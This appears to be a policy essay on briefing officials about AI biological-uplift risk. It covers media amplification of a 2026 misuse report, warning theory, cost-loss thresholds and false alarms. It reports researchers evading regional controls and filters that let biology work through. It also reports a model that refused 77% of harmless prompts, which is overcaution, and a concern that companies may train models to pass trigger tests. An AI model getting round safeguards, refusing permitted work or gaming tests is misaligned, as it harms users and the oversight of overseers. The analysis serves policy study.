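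Unlike a rate, a scenario shows the steps of an attack and where a safeguard might interrupt them, but added detail makes it more vivid and less likely. If a scenario has five steps, each with an even chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the whole sequence succeeds about 3 times in 100. A briefer who uses a scenario should give its overall probability in the same paragraph and leave out descriptions of suffering that don't bear on the decision. Sunstein notes that governments can raise concern by describing the worst case and lower it by changing the subject. Both are poor ways to treat an official who has asked for help weighing a risk.

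Experiments on outrage suggest that it also helps to compare a risk with normal background levels and to give an action standard, the level at which people should act. Peter Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to nuclear waste, which makes people angry, and to radon, which mostly doesn't. At the same level of risk, people found nuclear waste far more threatening, and the effect of outrage was about as large as that of a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Probability figures alone did little to calm people. Concern fell considerably when a trusted, neutral source gave both the comparison and the action standard, but the effect of outrage was still nearly as large as that of a 2,000-fold difference in risk.

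AI uplift has no natural background level, but the success rate of novices with only the internet can serve as one. The action standard could be a completion rate, agreed beforehand, at which regulators would require stronger safeguards. *A Social-Cognitive Perspective of Terrorism Risk Perception and Individual Response in Canada* (Lee and Lemyre, 2009) reports a national survey on chemical, biological and other forms of terrorism, in which people who felt able to cope responded best. The survey can't show that confidence caused the better responses, and its respondents were citizens preparing their own households. Officials can do much more than citizens about an AI company's safeguards, so anyone briefing them on the threat should also explain what they could require, what it would cost and how much of the risk would remain.

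Briefers sometimes play down a threat because they fear causing panic. In the survey by Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 79 per cent expected people to panic if a radioactive "dirty bomb" went off in their city, yet 93 per cent thought ordinary citizens had behaved responsibly during the 2001 attacks. The researchers note that panic is rare in disasters unless people have lost faith in the authorities. Of those surveyed, 89 per cent wanted the government to give honest, accurate information "even if the information worries people".

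## Foreseeing how others will amplify or play down a finding

An official briefed on uplift has often already heard about the findings from a newspaper, a colleague or a campaigner. Each of them will have shortened the original and changed its emphasis. The most widely used account of this process is the social amplification of risk framework, in which "amplification" means either strengthening or weakening a message about risk.

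### From an event to its secondary effects

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause huge reactions. They thought the radioactivity released at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident led to stricter rules, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and more opposition to nuclear power.

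The process starts with an event, which may be an accident or just the publication of a discovery. People learn about it through signals, which are pieces of information about the risk. The signals pass through "stations", such as the scientists who assess the risk, government agencies, the news media, campaign groups and circles of friends. People at each station take in only some of the signals, interpret them, judge them by their own values and compare views with their peers. They then send out a new message, which people at the next station treat in the same way.

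Kasperson and colleagues list four features of information that can strengthen a message: its volume, disputes among experts, drama, and the images that particular words call up. They expect volume to raise concern whether or not the information is accurate.

How people respond to an event depends partly on what they think it means for the future, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance, because people understand trains. A small accident in a genetic engineering laboratory may cause great concern, because it suggests that the technology is not under control. AI uplift is unfamiliar and arouses dread, so even a minor incident is likely to have a high signal value.

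The response then has secondary effects, which can reach people who had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of a contaminated cheese, French rivals celebrated at first, but worldwide sales of that type of cheese, from all producers, then fell by more than a quarter. Some secondary effects change the danger itself. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and startup are the riskiest stages of running a reactor.

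### Attenuation

Attenuation is the opposite process, in which a serious risk gets little attention. Kasperson and colleagues' examples include radon in houses, smoking and driving without a seat belt. People need some attenuation because nobody could cope with worrying about every hazard, but it can delay protection. In the US opioid crisis, the public response stayed muted before 2011 while the warning signs grew, and the crisis became a national emergency.

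Scientists themselves can be the first to play down a risk. In 1984, when the public was intensely concerned about food and groundwater, the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed a fumigant called EDB. It focused on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol also released significant amounts of EDB into the air. The public therefore heard about cancer risks from food and water but not from air.

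People can amplify or play down evidence on uplift when they repeat it. They may report the trial's null result as "AI doesn't help", or a record test score as proof that AI can help someone build a weapon.

### How well the framework has held up

Roger Kasperson returned to the subject with three new co-authors in *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022). They call it a conceptual framework rather than a theory, and found more than 50 research articles on it published since 2003. Much of that research measured media coverage, and less of it examined how coverage changes what people believe. Researchers had barely examined the four features of information before a recent study of offshore wind farms.

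Research reasonably supports some predictions about how others will amplify or play down a finding. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes a study of genetically modified foods by Frewer, Miles and Marsh. When worrying but unpublished findings brought a wave of media coverage, people saw more risk in these foods and less benefit. Perceived risk seemed to fall as coverage declined, but perceived benefit stayed lower for at least a year. In an experiment described in the 2022 article, messages about risk became shorter and less accurate as ten people passed them along a chain.

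The anthropologist Steve Rayner objected that the framework treats the experts' estimate as correct and everyone else's view as a distortion of it. The 1988 article explicitly denies that there is a "true" risk and a "distorted" one. But it also says that people respond too little to the risk from radon, and that judgment needs some standard. Busby and Duckett suggest dropping the standard and studying how groups come to hold views that others dispute. An essay from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, raises the related question of whether the coverage or the risk is being amplified.

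A briefer can avoid both objections by using "amplified" to mean only that a restatement makes a stronger claim than its source. Experts disagree about the true risk from uplift, but anyone can compare a newspaper's sentence with the one in the original report.

The framework's lack of predictions is a more serious weakness. In 1988 Kasperson and colleagues left open whether a full theory could ever forecast public reactions, and the 2022 article accepts that the framework is not predictive. Researchers who applied it to opioids found that it helped them organise the history but not judge whether society had responded appropriately. It is therefore a good checklist of who might change a message and how, but a poor guide to which message will spread.

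### What Anthropic reported in September 2026

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a 154-page report that included five cases of biological research with Claude. The users had bypassed controls that block access from certain regions, and Anthropic banned accounts in each case.

| Researchers' project | What happened |
|---|---|
| Grant application to enhance a virus, with the work planned at a military institute | Filters blocked the requests, but Claude later gave editorial help with research papers |
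| Study of how an animal virus adapts to mammals | Filters confined the researcher to the weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help |
| Grant application to study a virus by weakening it | Claude drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| Drug design based on venoms | Filters left the work largely unimpeded |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Filters left the work largely unimpeded |

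Anthropic described the people involved as working scientists and did not claim they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries. It took the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers were evading its controls to do work with both peaceful and military uses, and "not of the imminence" of a biological threat. The cases did not measure uplift, because there was no comparison group. They also have little bearing on the null result for novices, because the users were trained researchers.

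Anthropic itself was the first to amplify the five cases. It presented them as "misuse" in a report that also covered spies and fraudsters, and said it had picked the most notable activity it found. A reader could easily conclude that the scientists had done something worse than evade a regional block.

### How others restated it

Several outlets reported the purpose of the research as known when it was uncertain. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* described the models as "being used to develop biological weapons", and the Washington Examiner's headline was *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense now at the Council on Strategic Risks, who had read Anthropic's report before its release, called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological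 weapons developers" using AI, according to Volz's New York Times story *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. In the same story, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether the virus research "was meant to be weaponised". Weber may have had good reasons for his conclusion, but the report does not establish it.

Other changes were less obvious. Anthropic had reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. McPhillips's CNN story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, described all 35 as potentially concerning. It also quoted a line from the report's section on hacking about attacks no longer needing sophisticated attackers. In a story about biology, the line suggests that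 amateurs can now make weapons, but all five cases involved scientists. The headline of Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* also mentioned "Iran-linked cases", although Anthropic had named no country in the biology cases.

Some news coverage was careful. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reported that Anthropic did not know the researchers' aims. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) quoted the "not of the imminence" passage in their article for the news site Axios, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*.

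Many headlines used the word "blocked", which played the story down. In three of the five cases, the filters let most or all of the work through. In the first case, the operator of the banned accounts returned within days. Someone who read only the headlines would be too sure both that the researchers were making weapons and that Anthropic had stopped them.

### What people demanded

People proposed very different policies in response to the same five cases. Weber wanted only trusted researchers to have access to models this capable in biology. Anthropic also favoured trusted-access programmes, combined with filters for the most dangerous requests. Bettelheim and Owens report growing calls for the US government to review new models, and quote Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in support of such reviews. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that Greg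 Casar, a Democratic congressman, demanded that Congress ban "catastrophic AI uses like creating biological or nuclear weapons".

Casar had proposed a ban on superintelligent AI the week before, so the report gave him a new argument for regulation he already wanted. A ban on making weapons with AI would have done little in these cases, because nobody could tell whether the researchers were making any. Trusted access fits the evidence better, since it depends on who the user is rather than a guess about the purpose of each request. But it would burden legitimate scientists who lack the right credentials.

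In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026), who studies how viruses jump between species, writes that the disclosure added fuel to the debate over slowing AI. He criticises both people who expect AI to invent a virus that ends civilisation and biologists whose dismissiveness encourages complacency. He doubts that stronger safeguards on frontier models would prevent biological threats as well as they might prevent cyberattacks, and recommends preparing for pandemics of known viruses. Yet even he summarises the five cases as requests for help "enhancing pathogens or toxins", when one of the projects aimed to weaken a virus.

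### When governments hear the message

Restatements may also affect how states see each other. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published on 24 September 2026, Nathan Paxton argues that perceived capability may drive the risk of biological weapons more than actual capability does. Biological tools reveal almost nothing about their user's intentions, so governments have to guess at them. Paxton draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders act on their interpretation of ambiguous signals and tend to assume the worst of rivals.

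American politicians and AI executives want to keep the country's lead in AI and shut China out of the gains, while some of them warn that the technology could end humanity. Paxton thinks China might see this as a threat, and that its suspicion could spread from trade and technology to American intentions about biological weapons. If China responded with defensive work, the United States might see that as a threat too. Political scientists call it a security dilemma when each side's precautions alarm the other. This one could begin even if AI gave nobody any real uplift.

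Paxton offers no direct evidence of what Chinese officials believe about AI and biological weapons, and notes that such weapons are slow and unpredictable, which makes them less attractive to states. The closest public evidence is about chip sales. Two days after the misuse report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for continued limits on selling chips to China. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, report that a foreign ministry spokesperson responded by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". This suggests that Chinese officials see some American warnings about AI as hostile, but it does not suggest that they have changed their minds about biological weapons.

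The argument is still a good reason to be careful about naming countries. Anthropic named none in its biology cases, but Weber went on to name Russia, China and North Korea as developers of prohibited weapons, and readers could easily assume the scientists came from one of them. Direct contact may also reduce misunderstanding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI and CACDA Issue Joint Statement Calling for Stronger Biosecurity* announces priorities that the group shares with a Chinese arms control association, although neither can commit its government to them.

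### Planning for the retelling

Before releasing a finding, a briefer can list the people likely to repeat it and write the sentence each of them will want. This is how it might have worked for the five cases:

| Who will repeat it | What they may leave out | Sentence to give them |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | The unknown purpose | "Anthropic does not know whether scientists who evaded its controls were working on medicines or weapons." |
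| Legislators | The gaps in the filters | "Filters let most of the work through in three of five cases, and could not show whether it was for medicine or weapons." |
| Biosecurity specialists | The missing comparison group | "The cases show what trained scientists asked Claude to do, not how much better they did with it." |
| Diplomats | The absence of an accusation | "Anthropic named no country and did not conclude that any of the research was for weapons." |

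Each sentence makes the main caveat part of the claim, so cutting it would leave the sentence incomplete. Anthropic put its statement that it did not assert harmful intent in a separate sentence, which was easy to leave out. The "not of the imminence" caveat was in the same sentence as the main conclusion, and Axios quoted both together.

Putting a caveat in the same sentence as a number doesn't always work, because reporters paraphrase. Anthropic put "most of them ordinary civilian science" in the same sentence as the 35 research efforts, and CNN still dropped the phrase. One likely reason is that 35 was the only number available. Anthropic did not say how many of the efforts worried it, and a smaller figure for those would have been harder to misuse. A briefer should therefore give a number for the group that matters.

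Reviewers of a draft need the same preparation, since reporters will ask them for comment. The briefer could ask each reviewer how they would describe the finding, and point out any claim that goes beyond the evidence. Independent experts are free to go further than the source, but should make clear that the conclusion is their own.

Finally, the briefer should name someone before release to correct mistakes. That person should know the evidence and be able to answer the same day, because some effects can outlast the coverage, as the study of modified foods suggests. The briefer can give them a list of the most likely errors, including reassuring ones such as "blocked", with the correct wording beside each. Writing privately to the reporter is usually better than a public rebuttal, which repeats the claim and adds to the coverage. Not every post needs an answer. *Technical assistance in the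 field of risk communication* cites an argument by Wardman and Löfstedt that wider spread on social media does not necessarily mean greater amplification. The first errors to correct are those in the sources that the official and their staff read.

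## Deciding when the evidence justifies a warning

A briefer has to decide whether the evidence justifies a warning before planning how other people will retell it. For AI uplift, this means a strategic warning, or notice that a threat is developing, given before anyone can identify a particular attack. Historians and political scientists have studied such warnings for more than 60 years, mostly by asking why they failed. Some blame how analysts read the evidence, and others blame the leaders who should have acted on it.

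### Why warnings fail

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) shaped the field. In 1941 American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and ten days before the attack Washington sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning". Wohlstetter called the evidence pointing to the attack "signals" and the evidence pointing elsewhere "noise". Much of the noise was credible, since Japan really was preparing to strike in South-East Asia. The army in Hawaii expected sabotage, so it parked its aircraft close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. The signals look clear only in hindsight. With AI biological uplift, nobody yet knows whether the rising test scores or the null trial will prove to be noise.

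In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975), the management theorist Igor Ansoff asked what an organisation should do while the signals of a threat are still weak. He observed that the 1973 oil crisis surprised large companies even though forecasts of it had been available. He blamed planning methods that need precise information, which tends to arrive when little time is left. He described knowledge of a threat as growing in stages: a bare sense of danger, then its source, then its shape, and finally which responses would work. His "graduated response" starts with closer watching, moves on to preparations that keep options open, and leaves direct action until the threat is concrete. Experts on uplift know the source of the threat but disagree about its shape, which puts them somewhere in the middle of Ansoff's stages.

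Richard Betts doubted that reading signals better would do much to prevent intelligence failures. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that in the best-known failures, the leaders who received the reports usually made worse mistakes than the people who collected or analysed the information, because they disbelieved what they read or waited for certainty. Betts also thought most remedies have drawbacks. For example, analysts who always present the worst case either provoke wasteful reactions or end up ignored.

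*Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (Dahl, 2013) compared attacks that succeeded with attacks that intelligence helped to stop. General warnings often preceded the successful attacks but did little good. Prevention required a specific warning and a leader willing to act on it. Six months after Pearl Harbor, codebreakers worked out where and roughly when Japan would attack Midway, and Admiral Nimitz, who trusted them, had aircraft carriers waiting.

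This is discouraging for anyone briefing on uplift, who has only general warnings to give. But Dahl studied enemies whose plans could be discovered and who had to be stopped at a particular place. A government can require filters on AI models without knowing who might misuse them. It does need to know what evidence would justify requiring them, and a briefer can be specific about that.

Christoph Meyer and colleagues (2010) studied warnings of war and mass violence in *Recasting the Warning-Response Problem*. They treat a warning as an attempt to persuade, so its effect depends on how credible officials find the source, what the message contains, how it reaches them, and what else competes for their attention. An accurate, timely warning can therefore fail because officials don't know the source or because it includes no specific recommendation.

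### The cost-loss rule

None of these authors gives a number at which to act. Meteorologists have one, which they developed for people such as fruit growers deciding whether to protect an orchard from frost. Allan Murphy (1977) analysed it in *The Value of Climatological, Categorical and Probabilistic Forecasts in the Cost-Loss Ratio Situation*. If *p* is the probability of the event, *C* the cost of acting and *L* the loss that acting would avert:

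act if *p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently if *p* > *C* ÷ *L*

Suppose a precaution costs $5 billion a year and would avert a loss of $1 trillion. The threshold, *C* ÷ *L*, is then a yearly probability of 0.5 per cent. At 0.15 per cent, the expected loss is $1.5 billion a year, less than the precaution costs. At 1.0 per cent, it is $10 billion, twice the cost. Righetti's model gives roughly this rise, from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, for a future AI system. The rise crosses the threshold, although a disaster remains very unlikely in any one year. At exactly 0.5 per cent, the precaution would break even on average, even though it would be unneeded in 199 years out of 200.

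The simple rule assumes that acting averts the whole loss. Safeguards on AI can't do that, because part of the risk exists without AI. In the example, they can remove at most the added 0.85 points, which are worth $8.5 billion a year. If *e* is the share of the added risk that the safeguards remove, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the probabilities without and with the AI system, the rule becomes:

act if *e* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L* > *C*

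The safeguards would have to remove at least 59 per cent of the added risk to justify their $5 billion cost. If they removed half, they would cost more than they saved, even though the total probability was twice the 0.5 per cent threshold. An official who asks only whether the risk has crossed the threshold could therefore approve a precaution that isn't worth its price.

The rule also treats a 1-in-200 chance of losing $1 trillion as equal to a certain loss of $5 billion, but a government that fears ruin may reasonably act sooner than the rule recommends. The rule assumes that one party pays the cost and suffers the loss, whereas AI companies pay for safeguards and the public would suffer most of the harm from an epidemic. It also assumes that the decision can't wait, although waiting sometimes brings better information.

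The rule's most doubtful assumption is that somebody knows *p*. In the forecasting survey, the median estimate for a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3 per cent, which is below the threshold, but a quarter of the forecasters said 1 per cent or more. Because the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, the rule can't settle whether an expensive precaution is justified. It is more useful for calculating how much a precaution would be worth at a given probability. Even at 1 in 20,000, the 25th percentile of the estimates, removing the whole risk would be worth up to $50 million a year. Officials can therefore agree on cheap steps while they disagree about the probability, and can use the same calculation to guide spending at each stage of Ansoff's graduated response.

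Issuing a warning takes few resources, so the threshold for it is low. But a warning prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, and each time a warning isn't borne out, fewer people may listen to the next one.

### How analysts misjudged Iraq

Weak signals of a bioweapons programme are hard to interpret, because laboratories are easy to hide and much of the equipment has peaceful uses. In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, US intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had biological weapons and that most parts of its programme were larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons and found none.

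The claim that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants rested largely on one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. German intelligence had not let American officers interview him. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already judged that one of the sources who seemed to confirm his story was a fabricator, but nobody withdrew that source's report. The presidential commission on the failure, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported in 2005 that analysts had in effect begun to demand proof that Iraq had no such weapons. After the Gulf War, inspectors had found a nuclear programme much further advanced than the agencies had believed, and analysts reacted to missing that threat by setting the standard of evidence too low for the next one.

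Bayes' rule shows how much damage a repeated source can do:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio of each independent signal

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the signal is if the threat is real than if it isn't. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 per cent probability, or odds of 0.25, and receives four reports, each with a ratio of 3. If the reports are independent, the odds rise to 0.25 × 3⁴, or about 20, which is a probability of 95 per cent. If all four repeat one person's story, the odds rise only to 0.75, a probability of 43 per cent.

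Biology benchmarks raise the same difficulty. Righetti notes in the METR essay that scores on many benchmarks seem to be highly correlated, even across subjects. Ten rising scores are therefore much weaker evidence of danger than ten independent signs would be, but an official who sees them in ten separate charts may treat them as independent.

For *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel interviewed scientists and intelligence analysts to study how such judgments are made. She argues that analysts tend to assume that anyone can use a biotechnology method once it is public. When researchers announced in 2002 that they had made a virus from its published genetic sequence, many people took it as proof that terrorists could do the same. Vogel found that the work had depended on practical skill the laboratory had built up over years. When analysts assessed Iraq's supposed mobile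 plants, they focused on whether the equipment could work and gave less thought to who would run it.

Her argument supports those who see tacit knowledge as the main barrier to misuse, and it is a good reason to ask who could have used any given AI result and what training they would have needed. But her best-known cases are false or exaggerated alarms. Western governments underestimated the Soviet programme for years, and someone who studied only that case would probably recommend less scepticism about warnings.

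### Safeguards switched on without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy requires them for any model able to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached that threshold. Anthropic could not rule it out, because the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on related tests and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tested before. Under its policy, Anthropic had to apply the higher standard unless it had determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

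The main new safeguards were classifiers, separate AI models that monitor questions and answers and block a narrow range of material, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic said it acted early because it wanted the protections ready before it might need them and expected to have to improve them through use. It said it might return to the weaker standard if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold, and it offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted.

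OpenAI did much the same two months later. In its system card for ChatGPT agent (2025), it treated the product as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to Turner (2026), in *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, this was the first OpenAI model treated as reaching that level.

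Both companies put the burden of proof on anyone who thought their models were safe, much as the analysts of 2002 put it on anyone who thought Iraq had disarmed. But the companies admitted that they did not know and took a limited, reversible step, while the analysts turned their uncertainty into a confident statement, which the US government used to justify a war. A large possible loss is a good reason to act on a lower probability, but never a reason to overstate that probability. A briefer who mentions the companies' decisions should describe them as precautions, since an official could easily mistake "ASL-3" or "High capability" for a finding that the model can help make a weapon.

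Righetti, who helped to run the 2025 trial, argues in the METR essay that companies face two separate questions: when to start developing safeguards and when those safeguards must work reliably. Classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that starts only when a trial shows the danger will either release an unprotected model or delay its release until the safeguards are ready. Using safeguards early also lets developers fix filters that block legitimate questions.

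The 2025 trial supports this argument. Opus 4 came out in May 2025, and the trial's results followed in early 2026. Waiting for them would have taken Anthropic about nine months, and they were inconclusive.

Righetti proposes running a trial about every six months and using benchmarks for the models released in between. He accepts that a company might run a somewhat higher risk for a few months if misuse is unlikely and it can tighten the safeguards later. A company can't tighten them after publishing a model's weights, the files needed to run it, because nobody can recall the weights. Publishing weights should therefore require stronger evidence beforehand.

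### The MI5 warning

Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave a general warning of this kind on 13 October 2026. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that, of all the ways people might misuse AI, he worried most that terrorists would use it to make bioweapons, perhaps with pathogens that do not exist today. He also said that MI5 had caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods. CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reports that he said the potential biological danger had not yet been realised. He feared that "comparatively low sophistication actors" might gain capability if governments failed to put effective guardrails around AI.

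McCallum distinguished possible harm from what had already happened, which the analysts of 2002 did not. His statement is compatible with the null result because it was about what might happen. But it is not evidence of uplift, and his public remarks don't show how close anyone had come. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports the speech alongside a UK AI Security Institute finding that models had passed its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions. The institute had cautioned that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real-world work.

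By Dahl's standard the warning was weak, because it named no group and no plot. By Meyer and colleagues' standard it had a credible source and a large audience, but "guardrails" could mean almost any policy. McCallum did announce one concrete step, a new AI Threat Assessment Centre that brings security and technical staff together. Eleven days later, in *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the Cabinet Office announced up to £300 million of government funding and company commitments for a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen resilience to biological threats. Governments rarely arrange a programme of that size so quickly, so the speech probably did not cause it. Britain seems to have been preparing and warning at the same time, which is roughly what Ansoff recommended.

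### The case for waiting

Filters hinder legitimate research. Turner describes RefusalBench, a test in which the company Applied Scientific Intelligence gave 141 prompts to 19 AI models. The prompts came in sets of three that asked for the same task at different levels of risk. Strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent across models. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77 per cent of the harmless prompts, up from 33 per cent for the previous version, but caught no more of the risky ones, so *C* in the cost-loss rule rose and *e* did not. The company sells AI tools for biology, so it has an interest in the result. It also designed the harmless prompts to resemble dangerous ones, so the refusal rate for everyday questions is probably much lower. Even so, the increase is evidence against Righetti's hope that filters become less obstructive with use.

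Filters on closed models may also remove less of the risk than they appear to. Turner cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in the first half of 2026, and probably somewhat further behind unreleased models. If the developers of open models don't add lasting safeguards, filters on closed models mostly delay access to a given ability. A delay has some value, especially if governments use it to prepare, but it doesn't avert the whole loss.

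Another reason to wait is that nobody has validated benchmark scores as indicators of what novices can do. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, whose argument Turner summarises, proposes looking for "correlates of uplift". Researchers would record the steps at which a model's advice caused trial participants to make mistakes, find or write benchmark questions about those steps, and put them to each new model. The reanalysis of the 2025 trial has done some of this work. A second trial with newer models would have to show that novices do better when the models' answers improve, because one trial can't establish a correlation across models.

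Götting argues that waiting for better evidence can also be harmful, because a missed threat does vastly more harm than a false alarm. That is true of a pandemic, but it doesn't justify every precaution, since false alarms about a rare event will greatly outnumber real ones and each does some harm. Waiting makes most sense for rules that would burden every biologist who uses AI. There is little reason to delay developing and testing safeguards, since that work takes months and doesn't commit anyone to using them widely.

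### Writing the threshold first

In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) gives an example of a threshold that worked. In 2023, H5N1 influenza infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi recalls telling him to wait. The team had agreed beforehand to treat sustained transmission between people as the sign of an emergency. Officials compared records from nearby emergency rooms with those of earlier years and found no unexpected rise. Under the same threshold, they would have had to act if the numbers had been high.

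Panjabi wants triggers for AI and biology too, each with a matching action. His triggers are evidence that someone without advanced expertise used AI to solve problems that used to need an expert's judgment, an order for a worrying AI-generated sequence, and proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. These are much better than a benchmark score because they concern what people can do. But he doesn't quantify "substantially," and some of the actions are ways of detecting the trigger rather than responses to it. Independent testing before release, for instance, is how anyone would learn that a novice had solved an expert's problem. The influenza trigger was also based on years of hospital records, while the evidence on uplift comes from one trial.

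Governments that have not agreed a threshold tend to improvise. According to SecureBio, after Anthropic released Claude Fable in June 2026, the US Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it, because officials feared that users could bypass its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide, and the department later lifted its restrictions. SecureBio expects a similar surprise in biology to be harder to handle, because the danger is likely to grow gradually, with no clear threshold.

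A usable threshold specifies what someone will measure, the number that counts, who decides that the number has been reached, what happens then and by what date, and when the measure ends. Choosing the number means choosing how often to be wrong in each direction. Suppose that researchers repeat the 2025 trial with 77 novices using current models, and that 6.6 per cent of novices would succeed without AI:

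| Successes that trigger action | False alarm, if AI makes no difference | Missed, if AI doubles the success rate | At least one false alarm in ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 13% | 19% | 77% |
| 10 or more | 3% | 43% | 26% |
| 13 or more | 0.2% | 79% | 1.5% |

An official who waits for statistical significance, which would have required 13 successes in 2025, would therefore miss a doubling about four times in five. Someone who agrees with Götting about how bad a miss would be might act on eight successes instead, but with two trials a year would probably respond to at least one false alarm within five years. Larger trials reduce both misses and false alarms.

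For the official at the EU AI Office, a draft might read:

> If at least 10 of 77 novices using current AI models complete the three core tasks in an independent repeat of the 2025 trial, the Office will require tested safeguards on models of that ability within 60 days. The Office's independent scientific advisers will decide whether the trial was sound. The requirement will lapse after 18 months unless another trial reaches the same number.

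No regulator has adopted this threshold, and lawyers would have to check what the Office can legally demand. The draft also leaves out the internet group to keep the arithmetic simple. A real version should require that group to do clearly worse than the AI group, because AI safeguards can't remove an ability people have without AI.

Indicators that are easier to measure can trigger smaller steps. For example, if new models stopped giving the wrong advice that misled the 2025 novices, the Office could be required to commission a trial and companies to finish testing their filters. Nobody has validated this indicator, so it should not trigger anything larger.

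Publishing the threshold lets outsiders check later whether officials kept to it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) similarly ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack might happen. A drawback of publishing the threshold is that companies may train their models to score well on whatever test triggers a rule, or to refuse only that test's questions. The Office could publish the threshold and the action it triggers but keep the test questions secret and replace them each round.

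## Warning again after a false alarm

The draft rule for the EU AI Office would sometimes trigger action even if AI made no difference to novices, and a more cautious threshold would do so more often. Anyone who briefs officials on uplift for several years should therefore expect to raise a false alarm. Officials may then take the next warning less seriously, which researchers call the false alarm effect or the cry-wolf effect. Most of the evidence comes from weather, where forecasters issue enough warnings for researchers to count the false ones.

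### When a warning counts as false

A false alarm is a warning of an event that then doesn't happen. The US National Weather Service tracks how often it raises one:

false alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct warnings)

About 75 per cent of American tornado warnings are false alarms, partly because the weather service counts a warning as false if the tornado touches down outside the area or period the warning covered. In a near miss, the event happens but misses the people who were warned, or harms them much less than forecast.

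Other warnings are impossible to judge yet, including most of those about AI and biology. When the head of MI5 spoke of terrorists using AI to develop bioweapons, he gave no date or probability. The companies that switched on extra safeguards in 2025 said only that they could not rule the danger out, and no later event could prove that wrong. The forecasting survey did give a specific year, 2028, but its median estimate for a very large human-caused outbreak was about 2 in 1,000. If that estimate is right, 2028 will almost certainly pass without such an outbreak, and it probably will even if the estimate is off by a factor of ten.

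One prediction about uplift has been tested. The same forecasters expected LLMs to help novices finish the core tasks of the 2025 trial, but the LLM group did no better than the internet group. That false alarm was about a laboratory result, but an official could easily remember it as one about bioweapons.

### The evidence from weather warnings

The best-known early work is the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984), which drew on laboratory experiments. He threatened volunteers with an electric shock, called it off, and found that a second threat frightened them less. But people who are less afraid may not be less likely to protect themselves, and later researchers studied whether false alarms changed what people did.

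Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more, other things being equal. The evidence is strong in one respect, because it measures actual casualties. But the study did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning, and areas with many false alarms may differ in ways the statistical model missed.

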